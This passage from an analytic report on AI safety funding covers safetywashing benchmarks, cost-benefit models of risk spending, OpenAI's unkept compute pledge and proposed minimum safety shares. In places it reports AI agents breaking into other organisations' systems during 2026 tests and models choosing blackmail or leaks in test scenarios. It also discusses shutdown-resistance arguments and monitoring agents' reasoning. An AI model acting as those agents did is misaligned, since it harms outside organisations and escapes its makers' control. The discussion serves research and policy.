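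To find a way to detect this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then gave each model one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that best separates the models. The capability score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the test scores.

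They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The formula assumes there are no ties. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. If four models rank first, second, third and fourth in capability, and first, third, second and fourth in safety, the correlation is 0.8. The table shows some of the results.

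| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Reading questions used in research on supervising superhuman AI (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Fairness in decisions about loans, scholarships and the like (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
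| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.86 |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first four benchmarks look much like capability tests. Ren and colleagues found this pattern in about half of the safety benchmarks they examined. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues suspect that some companies do this for public relations, and that some researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

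Work aimed at superintelligence scored worse than work on bias, but the 0.89 does not show that research on supervising superhuman AI is really capability research. In a typical experiment, a weak judge answers questions with and without help from stronger models, and the researchers measure the improvement. If the models stay the same, the improvement can't come from using a larger one. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular.

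The correlations also don't show causation. Companies with the most capable models may do the most safety training, in which case both scores would rise together even if the training improved safety independently of capability. A benchmark can also track capability while measuring something valuable, since users are better off with a model that repeats fewer falsehoods. Ren and colleagues' best practical advice is that safety researchers should work on something else if ordinary progress will probably fix a problem anyway. This assumes that the trend will continue, which is doubtful for any property that people can measure only while they understand the model's answers.

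In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) later ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of bias can mislead too. One widely used test gives a short passage about John and Maria going to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is sexist or because it reads carelessly. Accuracy on the test correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with results on other bias tests. Companies often report this accuracy score as their only measure of bias, so they could claim progress against discrimination when their models have only become better at reading.

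Desai and colleagues also found that different tests of the same kind of safety often ranked models differently. This may mean that some tests are bad, or that "bias" and "refusal" each cover several things. Refusal, at least, was clearly separate from capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which makes them less useful to today's users.

How a test is scored can determine whether it appears to measure capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Overall accuracy, with safe and unsafe records counting equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16. On the benchmark's official score, a model that always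 answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

A model can also look safe because it is too weak to complete harmful tasks. Another benchmark that Wang and colleagues ran gives agents harmful tasks and rates an agent as safer the less it completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored safest of 18. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to finish them.

A funder can still use Ren and colleagues' idea as a first check by asking applicants whether their method improves safety at a fixed level of capability. The case for separate funding is strongest for problems that get worse as models improve. In fictional scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or leak information, Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour). They ran each model only once, so the size of this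 effect is uncertain.

### A future risk in the present

Loss of control used to be a standard example of a long-term problem. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, it involved advanced systems and distant, uncertain and extreme effects. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. These were existing systems, and the effects were immediate, documented and far short of catastrophe. But the agents had taken harmful actions that their makers had not authorised and did not stop in time, which is the kind of behaviour that people worried about superintelligence had long described.

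An agent trained to complete tasks may break into a system because doing so helps it finish, so the break-ins don't show that the agents had lasting ambitions of their own. A break-in is a problem for the targeted organisation either way, and a more capable agent trying to finish a task could do much more damage.

Research on containing agents is already useful. Before a test, engineers can limit which networks and passwords an agent can access. During the test, a second system can monitor the agent's actions and written reasoning and alert a person, who can stop the agent. Afterwards, investigators can trace what happened and change the safeguards. Companies have good reason to want all of this even if they have never worried about extinction, and researchers who do worry about it can test their methods on real failures instead of imagined ones. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which Gyevnár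 and Kasirzadeh found almost only in safety papers, has become useful for ordinary computer security.

Containment has the same limit as the other methods, because it works only while the monitor can understand what the agent is doing. *Against racing to AGI* notes that some safety methods work only while capabilities stay within a certain range. It adds that if competition makes companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety research. A method that would have stopped the agents of 2026 may need retesting on their successors, with less time to do it.

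## What share do cost-benefit models recommend?

Research that helps with both present and future safety makes it easier to choose between them, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Economists usually approach such questions by comparing a measure's cost with the value of the harm it prevents. Charles Jones of Stanford has done this to estimate how much of a country's income should go to prevention. Li Gan of Texas A&M has modelled the related question of how one AI company should divide its computing power.

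### The price of a 1 per cent risk

American agencies value a prevented death at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, not the worth of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

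*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this figure to extinction. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American output per person, about $85,000, but the payment would protect all the years people have left, perhaps 40 on average. If the danger lies in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the cost over that period at roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year.

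Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a precedent. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of its output while people limited their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk. He argues that countries have accepted costs on this scale for a smaller risk than many experts see in AI, but he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

These sums are the most that eliminating the risk could be worth. Real spending would only reduce the risk, so Jones needs a model of how much it falls as spending rises.

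### Jones's model

A typical person has an income and divides it between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. At the end of a period of T years, everyone dies with probability δ(x). Anyone who survives enjoys the rest of their life, which is worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption and β discounts the future slightly. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into

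s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The last term, v, is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000, v is about 180. Jones's cautious guesses of 0.01 for η and 1 per cent for δ give a share of about 1.8 per cent.

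For his main results he assumes a particular curve:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−ax)]

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and the parameter a sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the starting risk is 1 per cent over ten years and half of it is removable. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75 per cent.

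The table gives the recommended share of GDP to spend in each year of the period. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 per cent | 0.67 per cent |
| Starting risk of 0.5 per cent | 8.3 per cent | 0.39 per cent |
| Starting risk of 2 per cent | 23.2 per cent | 1.20 per cent |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 per cent | 0.93 per cent |
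| Four fifths of the risk is removable | 20.8 per cent | 0.39 per cent |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 per cent | 0.93 per cent |
| A year's GDP eliminates four fifths of it | 12.5 per cent | 0.57 per cent |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 per cent | 0.62 per cent |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 per cent | 0.56 per cent |

The two lowest shares come from pessimistic assumptions about what spending can achieve. But more effective spending doesn't always raise the share, because a country can get the same result by spending less.

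Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including starting risks from 0 to 2 per cent. The recommended share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the simulations and at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of them. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, or 290 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Jones kept 1 per cent as the headline figure when the paper became a book chapter.

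### A problem with the baseline

These shares look far too high, even if every assumption behind them is right. In the baseline, Americans would spend 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years, or about $134,000 a person, to cut the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person, or about a quarter of the cost.

The cause appears to be mixed units in the March 2025 draft. The model values remaining life at 180 years of consumption but counts a ten-year cut in consumption as if it lasted one year. This has the same effect as valuing a life at $100 million. The quick estimate of 1.8 per cent has the same fault. It should be 1.8 per cent of a single year's consumption, or 0.18 per cent a year for ten years.

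If we count all ten years, the baseline recommendation falls to zero. The recommendations in the rest of the table also fall to zero, except in the last row, where the figure falls to about 5 per cent. Most of the simulations would also give zero. This is because spending a whole year's GDP, $85,000 a person, removes only a quarter of a percentage point of risk, worth $25,000. A country that valued only people alive today should not spend the money.

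Jones's rule of thumb is to spend nothing when ξ × T × W is below 1, where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate and W is the value of removing all of it, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk is ten times lower, the result is 0.3, and if it is a hundred times lower, 0.03, so in both cases the optimal spending is zero. With consistent units, however, T drops out of the rule, and the baseline itself gives only 0.3, which is also below 1.

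This doesn't show that the right amount is zero. Jones's baseline makes safety very expensive, since it takes $29 trillion to eliminate half of the removable risk in the United States. Nobody knows the real price, and it affects the answer more than anything else in the model. The next table uses Jones's curve with the units corrected and varies the price and the starting risk. Each figure is a share of American GDP, spent every year for ten years.

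| Cost of eliminating half the removable risk | Risk of 10 per cent | Risk of 1 per cent | Risk of 0.1 per cent | Risk of 0.01 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $29 trillion | 15.8 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $2.9 trillion | 5.2 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 0 | 0 |
| $290 billion | 0.87 per cent | 0.54 per cent | 0.21 per cent | 0 |
| $29 billion | 0.12 per cent | 0.09 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

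When reducing the risk is cheap, people can disagree enormously about its size and still agree that the field should grow. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent. If eliminating half the removable risk costs $290 billion, the first should want to spend 0.54 per cent of GDP and the second nothing. If it costs $29 billion, their answers are much closer, at about $25 billion and $6 billion a year. Both sums are well above what private donors give to AI safety, though this comparison leaves out what companies spend.

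The zeros arise partly because, on Jones's curve, even the first dollar does a limited amount of good. If returns were logarithmic, as in the earlier section on neglectedness, the recommended share would fall roughly in proportion to the risk but never reach zero.

"Spending" in this model means anything that lowers the risk, including output lost by slowing AI down, so the figure is not a budget for safety research, which could hardly absorb hundreds of billions of dollars. The model also treats the United States as a single careful decision-maker, but in practice a company that takes risks with AI endangers everyone else. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

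### Do future people have to count?

The one row that still holds after the correction includes the welfare of a future generation as large as the present one. Longtermist philosophers would count far more people than that, which could justify almost any sacrifice by people today to reduce the risk. For this reason, Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think the argument is unsuitable for a democracy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

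With a 1 per cent risk from AI, Jones's corrected model matches them only if safety costs much less than he assumed. That seems likely for at least the first few billion dollars. A field of one or two thousand people has probably not used up its cheap opportunities, and some measures, such as testing a model before release, cost very little compared with building it. It is much less clear that the next hundred billion dollars would buy safety as cheaply.

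### Who gives up the computing power?

An AI company that wants to do more safety research needs chips as well as money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking those chips from capability research with taking them from paying customers. The model starts with a company that uses 50 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. It covers the 18 months between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms the top human experts, and assumes that the company's computing power doubles every six months.

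If the company takes chips from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it takes chips from capability research, progress slows. Halving capability research's share would delay the end of the period by about four months, because research speed depends on the square root of computing power.

A delay gives researchers more time to learn before each stronger model arrives, but it also means the company runs each dangerous model for longer, with more chances for something to go wrong. In Gan's baseline the extra learning matters more, so moving a unit of computing power to safety from capability research reduces the danger 25 per cent more than moving it from customers.

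Delay also makes customers wait longer for the best models. They may wait longer for extra chips too, because the company needs those chips for capability research until the period ends. If customers can use all those chips immediately, a late finish hurts them so much that the computing power for safety should come from their share rather than from capability research. If they can't use any, capability research should give up some of its share. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers can use 63.5 per cent of the company's computing power after the finish.

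This matters for proposals to slow AI down and spend the time on safety. A safety quota would slow a company's capability race only if the company met it by cutting capability research rather than by serving fewer customers. Gan notes that at least 73 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. In the model, cutting capability research is the better choice whenever that research takes more than 64 per cent, whatever customers can use afterwards. But the 73 per cent includes free users and internal work, so Anthropic's research share could be below 64 per cent.

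### From 75 per cent to 51

Jones tries to find the right amount to spend, but Gan sets a limit in advance on how much service customers can lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received over 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the company spreads this loss evenly over the period, safety research rises from 5 per cent to 14.8 per cent of its computing power. The probability of catastrophe, which in this model means permanent loss of control over AI, falls from 75 to 58 per cent.

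The company can reduce the probability to 51 per cent for the same sacrifice by starting with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and returning to 5 per cent once AI is halfway to the endpoint. Doing more of the research early works better because the knowledge gained protects against everything that comes later, and because customers lose less when models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

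The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and neither it nor the 51 per cent is an estimate of the real danger. The same example gives 40 per cent for a more careful approach. Gan reads this as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how quickly safety researchers learn, so the model assumes that research works well. If the pause lowered the probability only to 50 per cent, the same sacrifice by customers would leave a 58 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 51.

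Lower starting risks fall in a similar way:

| Assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed | After early safety research paid for by customers |
|---|---|
| 75 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 5.3 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2.6 per cent |

The division of computing power is the same in every row. If we cut the danger behind the 75 per cent figure a hundredfold, the starting probability would be about 1.4 per cent and the plan would halve it to 0.7 per cent. Gan's safety share would stay the same, because it depends on how much service the regulator lets customers lose. Someone who believed the danger was that low would presumably set a lower limit on that loss, but the model doesn't help them choose one.

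A looser limit increases safety, with diminishing returns. If customers could lose 69 per cent of their service, the best plan Gan found would reduce the 75 per cent to 21 per cent, provided they could use the freed chips afterwards. That plan also slows capability research, mostly early on.

The model's weakest assumption is that the danger ends when AI reaches the endpoint. Gan suggests that an AI that outperforms the top experts but is still under control might help make its successors safe. In a version where the danger continues, a steady safety share under the same 11.5 per cent limit leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. The model also includes only one company and uses a 12-month limit on delay to represent its rivals. It is more useful for comparing ways to pay for safety than for setting a company's safety share.

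### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Both models require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to such estimates in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and remain under human control. According to a summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they think these probabilities have no meaningful basis, whereas insurers have accident records to use when setting prices.

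They call the risk of catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was always going to hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the question. More observation won't reveal whether a nuclear war will happen, so they treat that risk differently.

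Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger partly because they expect organisations to catch a misbehaving system long before giving it an important job. In their example, a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" might take this literally and steal them, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. The break-ins of 2026 only partly fit this account. OpenAI paused some training in response, but the tests that revealed the dangerous behaviour had already caused some of the harm they were meant to prevent.

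A government that refuses to name a probability still has to decide how much to spend. If it spends nothing, it acts as though the risk were negligible or the remedy useless. In Jones's model, the benefit of each dollar is proportional to the risk, so if people have to decide before learning more, only their average estimate of the risk matters. Someone who sees a nine-in-ten chance that the risk is zero and a one-in-ten chance that it is 10 per cent should spend as if it were 1 per cent.

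Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the range of defensible averages is too wide to produce a precise budget. Jones's figure of 8.1 per cent doesn't show that range, because it is the average of the best shares in millions of hypothetical scenarios. A government has to choose one share without knowing which scenario it is in, and the best choice may differ from that average.

Their asteroid example also supports some spending, because astronomers needed telescopes and working hours to rule out the collision. Research that showed catastrophic misalignment to be impossible, or likely, would be very valuable to anyone deciding whether to spend 0.54 per cent of GDP or nothing.

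### Doubts about the argument for catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives a reason to lower the probability itself. He questions instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He replies that an agent can find something useful without doing whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

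A catastrophe requires much more than AI systems with an interest in power. Many systems would have to seek power so strongly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad examines two kinds of argument that they would and finds both inadequate.

One argument starts from training failures. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad points out that such examples usually involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand instructions and ordinary morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do, since a model can explain why an action is wrong and still take it during a long task. But Thorstad is right that failures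 like collecting too many keys are very different from overthrowing humanity.

The other kind of argument is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping options open. For example, an agent might be able to choose shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and reach any of nine others. If we shuffle the rewards among the ten outcomes at random, the agent must stay on to reach the best one nine times in ten. Most of these agents would therefore resist being switched off.

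Thorstad's counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains enough states, the same counting argument implies that most agents will choose to go there. Either this is an easy solution to the whole problem, or counting outcomes is a poor guide to what agents want. Thorstad leans towards the second view because training doesn't assign values at random, just as it isn't mere luck that a decent person prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her.

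Thorstad's paper shows that two prominent arguments are incomplete, but it doesn't show that AI is safe or address other routes to catastrophe. Jones worries about people using AI to design a deadly virus as well as about AI acting for itself. If each accounted for half of a 1 per cent risk, someone completely convinced by Thorstad would still put the risk at 0.5 per cent. On that split, doubts about power-seeking could halve the risk estimate in Jones's model, but not cut it a hundredfold. Gan's figures cover only loss of control, so they depend much more on the arguments that Thorstad criticises.

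### Spending on resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments spent money on resilience, which means acting now to improve society's ability to cope with surprises. Austin ML Journal Club lists four kinds of measure:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and policy skills that good defences require
- measures that help however AI develops
- measures that assume AI stays under human control

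Much of this would happen outside AI companies. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so training a model to refuse bad requests will not stop fraud. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences whether or not a customer used AI to design them. Defenders can also use AI. Google has added language models to the tools it uses to find faults in open-source software, so that programmers can fix them before attackers can use them.

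Some of these measures pay for themselves even if the risk of catastrophe is zero. If $1 billion spent on hospital networks prevents $1.2 billion of ordinary damage from hackers, the spending is justified whatever the chance of an AI takeover. Suppose another $1 billion pays for research whose only benefit is to lower the probability of extinction by a thousandth of its current value. If each life is valued at $10 million and only Americans alive today are counted, the research is worth buying if the risk is above about 0.03 per cent. It returns 34 times its cost at a risk of 1 per cent, but only a third of its cost at 0.01 per cent. People who hold those two estimates of the risk would therefore disagree about whether to fund the research, but both would find the hospital project worthwhile.

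Resilience is therefore the safer thing to fund for someone who distrusts all the probabilities, but it may not be better for someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent or more. Filters and secure networks would help against an AI system about as capable as today's best hackers, but a superintelligence might get past all of them, and then only research on controlling it would have helped.

Some measures also work against each other. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available, including as open-source models, because they fear that a few companies or governments will gain too much power. They acknowledge that wide availability could release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if one is possible. Restricting access could contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power. They doubt that compromise can resolve this conflict, so in his slides *AI as Normal Technology*,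 Narayanan advises governments to improve resilience and promote the spread of AI. He thinks there is work to do on catastrophic risks but "we're on track".

Hospital security and DNA screening don't raise this conflict because they don't change anyone's access to powerful AI, so people on both sides can support them. Most of the money for these measures would go to hospitals, software maintainers and DNA companies rather than AI researchers, so a country could spend heavily on reducing catastrophic risk without raising the share of safety research that concerns superintelligence.

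## What shares have been proposed, and were they delivered?

The best-known proposals for how much effort should go to AI safety are round numbers, not results from models like Jones's or Gan's. The people who chose them mostly wanted to show that current effort was far too low. Some are shares of research budgets and others are shares of computing power, so a larger percentage is not always a larger amount.

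### A third of research budgets

In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, including Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024.

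The one-third share was meant to cover much more than superintelligence. The research they wanted included ways to supervise systems that produce false but convincing answers, ways to reduce bias, and defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. They asked for this work to account for powerful future systems but set no separate share for advanced AI risk, so a company could reach a third while spending very little on loss of control.

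Bengio and colleagues justified the increase by noting that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were on safety, while investment in training the most advanced models was tripling each year. They also thought that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. These reasons support a large increase, but not a third in particular. Bengio and colleagues described a third as comparable to what the same organisations spend on capabilities, so they may have wanted the two to be roughly equal, with the rest of the budget going to other work. If a company did only safety and capability research, a third for safety would still leave twice as much for capabilities.

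This was a request rather than a pledge, and no system tracked who complied. One published figure is far below the requested share. Gan cites Anthropic's measurement that safety used about 6 per cent of its research computing power in one week of 2026. That figure covers only one week at one company, and computing power is only part of a budget. If a third is the right share and returns are logarithmic, a company that stayed at 6 per cent would waste 29 per cent of its research resources, in the sense used in the section on neglectedness, while one that reached 25 per cent would waste less than 2 per cent.

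### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. In May 2024, both leaders resigned. OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its remaining members, about 25 people, other work in the company.

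Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to 20%. About six people familiar with its work told him that the company's ordinary quarterly budget gave it far less. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published one set of experiments, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

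The sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and lost his influence in the company. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. All of them spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so there is little doubt that the shortage was real.

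It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the announcement gave no schedule. According to one of the sources, the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. Under the first reading, the team would have received four times as much computing power as under the second. Under the third, OpenAI could have been on schedule when it closed the team.

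The promised amount was a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the company's total would also have shrunk each year. If the total doubled every year, the share would be 10 per cent after one year and a little over 1 per cent after four. If the total doubled every six months, the share would be 5 per cent after one year and less than 0.1 per cent after four. The team would probably have needed more computing power over the same period, since it was supposed to study increasingly capable models.

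Later in 2024 OpenAI said that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, and that it was still keeping it. The 2023 announcement had presented the new team and the computing power together, and people who followed the company generally assumed that the computing power was for the team. Under the broader reading, OpenAI could count tests of products it was about to release, even though the announcement was about superintelligence. When Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn took to mean more work on current models and less on theories about future ones. Without a breakdown of the company's computing power, outsiders can't tell whether it kept even the broader promise.

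### Minimum shares set by law

A government could require a minimum share instead of relying on a promise. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that American AI companies use at least 70 per cent of their total computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making AI more capable, a deliberate limit meant to slow AI development and so reduce existential risk.

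The AI Futures Project proposes starting the minimum share for safety research at about 5 per cent, which it considers low enough that the policy would do little damage even if companies spent the whole share on capabilities. The government would then raise it to about 25 per cent once the research seemed to be improving safety without advancing capabilities too much. A company could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to outside safety nonprofits. The AI Futures Project offers these numbers as examples and says it spent less than a week on the ideas.

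The next table converts the figures to the same two totals. It treats research budgets as consisting entirely of computing power. In the rows for the AI Futures Project, customers get exactly 70 per cent of a company's computing power. In the other rows, research gets 55 per cent, as it does at the start of Gan's model.

| Proposal or measurement | What counts | Share of all computing power | Share of research computing power |
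|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in one week of 2026, according to Gan | Safety research | 3 per cent | 6 per cent |
| AI Futures Project, first stage | Published safety research | 5 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Bengio and colleagues | Safety and ethical use | 18 per cent | 33 per cent |
| AI Futures Project, later stage | Published safety research | 25 per cent | 83 per cent |

Giving safety research a quarter of all computing power is a more drastic proposal than giving it a third of a research budget, though it sounds more modest. Safety research would get 25 per cent of a company's chips instead of 18, and capability research would get 5 per cent instead of 37.

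Even the AI Futures Project thinks a limit on the risk each company creates, judged by independent assessors, would be better than a minimum share. A constant share gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group thinks time is worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can do more of the safety research themselves. Under a risk limit, a company could also get credit for running a less efficient system whose reasoning people can follow. That choice might reduce the danger a great deal without adding to the company's share of safety research.

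The risk limit, though, would need assessors who could reliably estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Minimum shares require less of the government. They also apply equally to every company, whereas an official could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company the government disliked.

### Slowing down to gain time

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort that would make it possible to slow, or "pace", automated AI development. Some of the proposals that followed focus on gaining time for safety research rather than setting its share.

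Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies used them to improve alignment. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much about those problems from them. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the areas he thinks a slower pace would leave more resources for: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation.

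Extra time can partly replace a larger share. Suppose a company uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety and would reach a dangerous level of capability in 18 months. If it takes 30 months instead, with the same number of chips, it will do as much safety computing as if it had used 8.3 per cent over 18 months. The delay also gives people longer to think about their results, which more chips can't do. But the company will still have used 95 per cent of the extra year's computing power for other things.

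The Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, proposes that the government act only if automated AI research crosses a threshold of serious risk. The government would then encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to making AI safer, making society more resilient, or helping more people use existing AI. As described, the proposal would let a company comply by serving more customers and adding nothing to safety research. That would slow the dangerous research, but it would not guarantee that anyone used the extra time to solve the safety problem.

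Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the institute's plan, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they concentrate on preparations that would be cheap or useful even if the danger proves small. One recommendation is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the American government's centre for testing AI models. This is an absolute amount, so anyone can check whether Congress has provided it.

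### What Anthropic moved after the incidents

Anthropic reportedly reassigned about 150 engineers to safety work after the break-ins of summer 2026. That is nearly four times the 40 safety staff McAleese estimated the company had in 2025, but only about 3 per cent of its 5,300 employees. The number alone doesn't show how many of the engineers went to alignment research, how many went to securing the company's own systems, or how long they will stay. If most of them are securing test environments, the move addresses the problem the break-ins exposed but adds much less to superintelligence research.

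People who can see inside a company could find out whether it delivered the share it promised. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees so they can check whether a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could have checked a promise like OpenAI's from the first quarter onward, if the company had told them what to count.

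### What AI researchers want

In surveys, AI researchers broadly support more safety research, though not any particular share. AI Impacts has asked them several times whether society should give the subject a higher priority. In 2016, 48 per cent wanted a higher priority and 12 per cent a lower one. The table shows how the answers changed. Its second row comes from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences.

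| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Want safety research to have higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 2019 | 524 | 17 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 2022 | 738 | 17 per cent | 69 per cent |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15 per cent | 70 per cent |

Most of the people contacted never answered. If those who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the 70 per cent figure is too high. A majority of everyone contacted in 2023 would still favour more safety research if about 47 per cent of the people who didn't answer agreed. That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it.

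These surveys also defined safety research broadly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 results, describes it as research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. Examples included research on long-term existential risks, interpretability, and policies to maximise AI's public benefits. The 2019 survey described safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could easily want more of this kind of research. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that different definitions may explain part of the increase since 2016, although AI Impacts found a similar increase in its own surveys.

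About 55 per cent of respondents in 2023 also said that concerns about AI's future risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. If the people who answered the two questions had similar views, at least a quarter believed this and still wanted more safety research. They may have wanted it for ordinary reasons such as reliability, or thought the public was worried about the wrong dangers.

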